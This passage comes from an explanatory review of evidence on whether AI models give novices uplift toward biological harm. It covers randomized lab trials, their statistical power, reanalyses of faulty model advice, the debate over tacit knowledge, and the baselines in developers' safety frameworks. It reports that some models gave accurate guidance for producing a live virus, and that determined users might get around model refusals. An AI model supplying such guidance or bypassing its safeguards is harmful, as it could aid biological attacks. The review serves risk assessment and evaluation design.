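The actual interval rules out very little. At the lower end, AI users would succeed a quarter as often as internet users, perhaps because bad advice wasted their time. At the upper end, they would succeed more than two and a half times as often. If the internet group's true success rate is 6.6%, the AI group's could be from about 1.6% to 17%. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with AI reducing novices' chance of success, leaving it unchanged or doubling it, and does not show that the two groups were equal.

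The trial was this imprecise because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate would require roughly 250 to 300 people per group.

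*Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and occupied four people for over a year. At that rate, a trial with 500 to 600 participants would cost between $6 million and $7.5 million. METR points out that leading biology benchmarks can be expensive too, with LAB-Bench at an estimated $2.9 million.

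Forecasters expected risk to rise by less than the uplift measured in a trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Partial progress

Counting only the people who finished the whole sequence discards most of the data. Only four AI users and five internet users finished it, for example, but 53 AI users and 42 internet users learned to grow cells. Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable each possible size of the effect is. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant skill.

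The statistical model's best estimate is that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). These figures suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely, at least for these novices with these AI models. However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

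AI users also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, all but the last step of assembling DNA, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. (The count in Active Site's summary is 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry over into later steps. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped.

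AI also saved time on at least one task: AI users succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average than internet users, and in fewer attempts. This could matter to someone who has only a few weeks, even if an internet user would eventually reach the same point.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

One explanation for the small effect is that a chatbot can describe a procedure but can't give a novice the tacit knowledge to carry it out, such as manual skill and practiced judgment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people in biology. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits this explanation. AI users also became less convinced during the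 trial that the models were helping them, while internet users became more convinced that AI would have helped.

But the task on which AI seemed to help most, growing cells, also depends heavily on practical skill. AI users did worst relative to the control group at assembling DNA. That task begins with a problem they could solve entirely on a computer, which was to choose the right materials from a supplied list and a suitable method for combining them.

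Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see what had gone wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, explain that the original analysis had given credit to anyone whose request included the right materials, even if the person had also asked for several wrong ones. The new analysis looked at what each person used in their final attempt:

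| AI users who... | Original count | New count |
|---|---|---|
| took part | 77 | 77 |
| requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| had the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| also had a suitable method | not counted | 29 |
| succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The original count showed that 44 people had the right materials and still failed, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. The new count divides the 65 AI users who failed at this task into 17 who had a workable plan, 31 whose plan could not have worked, and 17 who never requested any materials. Nearly half therefore failed because of their plan.

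Among the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate of success at the practical part, since the people with bad plans might have failed there anyway. The people with workable plans may also have been more careful or capable than the rest. Most of them still failed, so practical skill was still a serious obstacle.

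The models gave incorrect advice many times in the transcripts. Hong and colleagues had also noticed this, and found that AI users requested their first materials sooner than internet users but were no more likely to request the right ones. Bad advice may explain why AI gave no advantage on this task. The counts for AI users alone can't prove this, because internet users had the same task and may have made just as many mistakes.

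If bad advice was a major cause, better models should help more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most in the trial, and that they handle poorly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. As a rough calculation, if all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 AI users (32%) would have completed the task, about 1.8 times the internet group's 18%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the people with bad plans were as skilled as the others. It also depends on novices following the better advice, which an analysis of old transcripts can't test.

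### Why the two 2026 studies differ

Zhang and colleagues found that AI more than tripled novices' accuracy, while Hong and colleagues found no significant uplift in the laboratory. Differences between the models can't explain much of this gap, because both studies relied mainly on the leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The tasks were very different. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants had to produce an answer or a program, which a model can write, so a novice who understands nothing can get full credit by copying a correct answer. In the laboratory, participants also had to carry out the advice they received, and a mistake at any later step could spoil days of work.

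The studies also counted success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each question separately, so every correct answer raised the average. Active Site's main outcome required success at three difficult tasks, so someone who completed two counted the same as someone who completed none. Its results for individual tasks look more favorable to AI.

The internet users in the laboratory probably benefited from having up to 156 hours to search, watch videos and learn from failed attempts. The people who answered the Virology Capabilities Test had at most an hour and a half per question. AI is likely to give a larger advantage under a short deadline, when the main difficulty is finding the relevant information. AI users saved six days in growing cells, which suggests that Active Site might have found a larger difference if it had ended the trial earlier.

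The users also differed. The ten people who answered the written questions had little background in science, whereas half of Active Site's participants came from biology-related fields. Those in the control group presumably knew better what to search for, which would leave less room for uplift. The laboratory participants also varied greatly in how much they used AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. But those who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so lack of use is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

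The results are also closer than "more than triple" and "no significant difference" suggest. With a control accuracy of 5%, Zhang and colleagues' interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. Active Site's interval for the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The ranges overlap slightly, mostly because the laboratory trial was so imprecise.

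## What a claim of uplift should demonstrate

A trial may find uplift on a laboratory task, but whether the model also makes a biological attack more likely depends on who would attempt one, what else they would need and what would stop them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps needed to argue that a model increases such a risk. The paper is about open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone can download, but the same steps make sense for other models.

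### From uplift to marginal risk

The framework has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning the harm that such people could cause without the model.
3. List the existing defenses, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, which is what the model adds once existing risks and defenses are taken into account.
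5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

An internet-only control group provides no information about defenses, so even a perfect uplift trial covers only part of the list.

Kapoor and colleagues examine two cases and reach different conclusions. In one, they find that open image models add considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images made without the subject's consent. People have long made such images with Photoshop, but open models made this far easier for people without Photoshop skills. The models also run on ordinary laptops and even phones, so nobody can withdraw them.

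The other case is software that searches for security flaws. Attackers already had good tools for this, and defenders could use the same AI models to find and fix flaws first, so the marginal risk seemed low in early 2024. That judgment relied on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced a model that, given suitable tools, can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without a human directing every step. Astra's weights are not public, but the assumption now looks much weaker, and an estimate of marginal risk can evidently go out of date within three years.

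Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biosecurity, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Four of the seven gave no evidence of marginal risk, including the biosecurity study, which also left out the existing risk, the ease of defense and its own uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete analysis may still reach the right conclusion, but it is not enough to show that open models increase the risk. Their own framework doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

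### The evidence on biology in 2025

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the published evidence on biological risk. In the earliest study it discusses, three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make agents capable of causing pandemics widely accessible. They had no internet-only group, so they couldn't know how far the students would have got with a search engine.

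RAND and OpenAI later added an internet comparison and found no significant uplift. Peppin and colleagues write that every study with such a comparison found a non-significant increase in risk, but their table includes Claude 3, for which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without making clear whether it was statistically significant.

The trials were too small to support the conclusion that the language models available at the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet, because they could easily have missed a real effect. That conclusion also concerns models from 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's 2025 planning trial and Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study of novices both found clear uplift on written tasks, so it is no longer true that nobody has measured uplift over the internet.

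Peppin and colleagues make a second argument that these newer results don't address. Information is only an early part of what they call the biorisk chain, which runs from intention through planning and laboratory work to the release of a pathogen. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and skill. They cite some estimates that only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access.

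The barriers that remain after planning keep the absolute risk low, but they don't cancel the relative increase from a model's help with planning. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of producing a workable plan, and a novice with a workable plan has a 1% chance of completing everything else. The overall chance is 0.05%. If a model triples the chance of a workable plan, the overall chance also triples, to 0.15%. The relative increase would be smaller if the people who need a model's help to plan were also clumsier in the laboratory, which is plausible.

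Peppin and colleagues also consider biological design tools, AI models trained on data such as protein sequences. They think these tools add little immediate risk, because using them well takes expertise and the data needed to improve them is expensive and scattered. They stress that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the potential for AI to increase biological risk, and describe the danger as a future one.

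### Is lack of laboratory skill a safeguard?

Much of this reassurance depends on how much tacit knowledge an attacker would need. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments wrongly assume weapons development requires such knowledge. They discuss people who carried out complex technical projects without formal expertise, including a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011. They also review earlier efforts to document how scientists produce viruses, as evidence that text can convey much of the work.

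Brent and McKelvey then talked to three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and report that they gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. If Brent and McKelvey are right, models that most assessments considered safe were already dangerous and, as they acknowledge, better tests may come too late to matter.

The conversations are good evidence that the models could describe the work correctly. They are weaker evidence of uplift, which also depends on whether a novice could follow the guidance and what the same person could have done without it. The Norwegian case cuts both ways. It shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult technical work from written sources, but he did so years before chatbots could have helped him, so it is really evidence of a high existing risk. (Making explosives is also chemistry, and living cells fail in different ways.)

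Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026) that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognize common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years. Only the hardest skills, such as diagnosing new kinds of failure, take years.

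Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only the foundational skills. These are well documented, and many procedures tolerate some mistakes. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems. But most of those people had teachers and working laboratories, so the fact that basic skills are common doesn't establish that a novice can easily acquire them alone.

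Active Site's trial is a better test of this, and its results support both sides. More than half of the internet users learned to grow cells without a teacher, which suggests that people can learn a single basic skill this way. But only 6.6% completed all three core tasks in eight weeks. People may be able to learn each skill by itself but still find it hard to complete a sequence that requires several in that time.

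If Jia and colleagues are right, inexperience is a poor safeguard with or without AI. That would raise the estimate of existing risk, but it wouldn't by itself show what a model adds. It would also make any help with planning more dangerous, because fewer people with a good plan would fail in the laboratory.

### Novices and experts

Most of this debate is about novices. Another view is that uplift to experts matters more, because they know what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer, and so can benefit from a better model sooner. By the time a trial shows that untrained people can do dangerous work with a model, trained people may have had useful help for a long time. Some past attackers had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific education, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefense researcher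 sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

Brent and McKelvey likewise argue that current benchmarks miss the help models give skilled people. SecureBio tested unreleased OpenAI models and found that they could plan experiments at the level of ambitious postdoctoral projects. The models usually steered dangerous questions towards safer answers, but SecureBio had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around this. It concluded that helping experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

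The main argument for focusing on novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a biological attack if they could. Among the 30,000 people who may already have the skills and access, the expected number of attackers is 0.03. A model that doubled these people's chances of success would have the same effect as adding another 0.03 attackers, while one that gave the same ability to 3 million more people would add three, a hundred times as many.

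That calculation assumes that the wish to attack is unrelated to expertise, but an organized group can recruit experts or send its members to study. It also assumes that a model can turn millions of novices into capable attackers, which no trial has come close to showing. The two concerns need different trials in any case, because a virologist may lack only one piece of knowledge while a novice may not know what to ask, so results from one group can't be applied to the other.

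### "It is already on the internet"

The usual reply to claims of uplift is that the information is public. Peppin and colleagues note that in January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology argued that language models provided no information beyond what was already on the internet, and so did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon.

If the claim is that a model reveals a secret, showing that the information is public refutes it. Public availability also refutes a claim of uplift if the people in question could easily have found, understood and used the information themselves. For example, a model that only repeats a well-known Wikipedia article gives them nothing they lacked. But information on the internet can still be hard to find. GPT-5 found existing solutions to ten Erdős problems after mathematicians had searched for them without success.

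Finding information is also only the first part of the work. The reader may then have to combine details from sources that use different terms, and decide which to trust when they disagree. A model can find and combine much of this information in seconds, but it is less clear that models help novices check it. About half of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study were unsure what to do when their own checks conflicted with a model's answer, and in Active Site's trial bad advice may have spoiled many plans.

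If the argument from public availability is right, an internet-only group with enough time should do about as well as a group with AI. That prediction failed on the Virology Capabilities Test. It did better on Zhang and colleagues' long planning task, for which everyone received the relevant paper, and in Active Site's eight-week trial, although the trial's result is too imprecise to confirm it.

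Saving time matters less to an attacker who can spend weeks than to one who would give up after an afternoon, so even a model that only saves time could increase the number of people who get far enough to be dangerous. However, Kapoor and colleagues mention the possibility that access to information is not a major barrier. In that case, even a model that revealed a secret would add little, and society would do better to put its defenses at later stages.

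### The baselines in safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take when a model has them. A threshold such as "significantly help" is incomplete without a baseline, because help is always relative to what people could do otherwise. The current frameworks choose very different ones:

| Framework | Capability or decision | Compared with |
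|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making known types of weapons | Not stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replacing scarce specialists in the development of new weapons | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
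| Google, April 2026 | Whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable | Among other things, other publicly available models and their safeguards |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, as a baseline in two places. One is the threshold for "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The other is a general rule that a tracked danger must be "net new", meaning that people could not already have caused it with existing tools, such as those of 2021. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research uses 2024 instead.

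That baseline may soon change. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But when OpenAI classified Astra's hacking ability two weeks later, it still used the framework and linked to the April 2025 update, so at that point it was still measuring biological uplift against the 2021 baseline.

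Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives its 2023 baseline only in a footnote, as an example. That baseline includes GPT-4, so it is harder to exceed than the web of 2021. For known weapons, the policy's threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people, but the threshold does not specify a baseline for comparison. Two evaluators could therefore accept the same trial results and still disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold.

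Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) considers other current models at a later stage, when Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. The framework says that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk added by the release "is likely low". This is the argument from public availability, with other companies' models in place of the web. It may well be true of each release, but if several developers release similar models and each points to the others, no single release adds much risk by this measure, even if together they add a great deal.

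The thresholds are also vague about how many people a model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the "High" threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In Active Site's trial, 6.6% of novices completed the core sequence without AI, so a threshold of 0.01% would be meaningless for such a task. A threshold of 100% would exclude a model that enabled half of novices.

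A company's decision to apply a safeguard does not prove that its model gives uplift. OpenAI's safety report *ChatGPT agent* classifies the agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, but acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to novices. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High", including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Such decisions may be sensible, but anyone who wants evidence of uplift needs the test results behind them.

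### A moving baseline

Even a framework with a clear baseline must account for people's ordinary tools improving. Search results now include AI-written summaries, so a person who "only uses the internet" may be using a language model without choosing to. Whether that person belongs in the control group depends on what the trial is supposed to measure.

Suppose 5% of novices could complete some task with the tools of 2021, and each new generation of models makes success 1.4 times as likely as the one before:

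| Tools available | Success rate | Compared with the previous row | Compared with 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 5.0% | – | 1.0 |
| First generation | 7.0% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Second generation | 9.8% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Third generation | 13.7% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Fourth generation | 19.2% | 1.4 | 3.8 |

A trial that compares each generation with the one before would have to detect a ratio of 1.4 every time. A trial the size of Active Site's would probably miss it, so the developer could report no significant uplift four times in a row while the success rate almost quadrupled. Comparing each generation with a baseline fixed at 2021 would show the accumulated change.

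But a fixed baseline can't show what the newest model adds. If the fourth generation had brought no improvement, it would still have the third's ratio of 2.7 compared with 2021. Withholding it would then make little difference if the third were already available to everyone. Accumulated change is more relevant to deciding whether a kind of model needs safeguards, but a developer who wants to know what a particular release will change needs a current baseline.

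A baseline fixed in the past is also increasingly hard to reproduce. Researchers can block chatbots, as Active Site did, but the web of 2026 has pages and videos that did not exist in 2021, some of them AI-generated. Participants may also have learned from chatbots before the trial began. A control group without AI therefore only approximates people in 2021, and probably does somewhat better than they would have.

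For *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials and found that changing models and shifting user baselines repeatedly strained the usual assumptions of a controlled experiment. A trial takes months, so both the model it tested and the internet it used for comparison may be out of date by the time its results appear.

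### Published advice on evidence

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* collects 33 guidelines for such trials, drawing on fields such as medicine and psychology. It advises researchers to monitor whether control participants use AI against the rules and to keep the model version fixed. Peppin and colleagues want studies to report what people can do with existing tools, including the internet. For biological design tools, they suggest a further baseline of training a model only on data from before a certain date and testing it on later problems, which would help separate recall from the ability to solve something new.

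The choice of users is harder, since researchers cannot recruit terrorists for a trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, says researchers must therefore assume which traits of an attacker matter and find participants who share them. It warns against using AI company employees, who may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to state which people, tasks and models a result applies to, and to treat a single study as evidence about that combination rather than AI in general. By that standard, Active Site's result applies to novices working in a supplied laboratory with mid-2025 models.

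*STREAM (ChemBio)* advises researchers to explain how they chose the task and the measurements, and whether they consulted experts, in as much detail as they can without publishing dangerous information. It doesn't recommend one best task design. Biology trials are harder for outsiders to check than most other experiments, because researchers may have to withhold the details needed to check them.

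*Principles and Guidelines* sets a threshold of p = 0.005 for new claims of cause and effect, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given effect then requires about 70% more participants. At Active Site's cost per person, a trial able to detect a doubling would cost roughly $10 million to $13 million instead of $6 million to $7.5 million. A strict threshold protects against false claims of uplift, but it makes a real danger easier to miss. That may be the worse mistake here, so it helps that the guidelines also ask for effect sizes with confidence intervals.

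*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos pilot study, rejects this approach. It argues that statistical power and hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. One of its reasons is that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's framework, under which a model that reaches "High" can't go on sale without extra safeguards. But detailed description has already been useful, since chat transcripts and notebooks showed that many of Active Site's AI users had failed because of a bad plan. *STREAM (ChemBio)* takes a position in between, accepting that small studies can be informative as long as nobody overstates their results.

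The link between test scores and real-world risk is the weakest part of the evidence. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that eight developers relied most often on public benchmarks, on which models had quickly reached very high scores. It was uncertain what those scores meant for real attacks, because even benchmarks of practical laboratory skill leave out many complications. SecureBio, which makes some of the most widely used of these tests, also calls the relation between scores and real-world risk an open question in its *2025 in Review*. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, announces a long review mostly about this question, based on his notes on benchmarks, human trials and safety frameworks.

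Peppin and colleagues propose studying the whole chain from intention to harm, with help from experts in biology and risk management. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* suggests a cheaper approach, using one large trial to calibrate many small tests. Researchers would record in detail where participants failed and where AI helped them, then match each point to a benchmark that measures the relevant ability. When a new model came out, they could rerun the benchmarks and estimate how the trial would have gone with that model.

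Using benchmarks instead of trials would help with the moving baseline, because benchmarks take hours and trials take months. But it would work only if a better score reliably meant better help for a person, and Zhang and colleagues found that novices often did worse with a model than the model did alone. A benchmark on which every new model gets nearly full marks also can't show which model would help a novice more.
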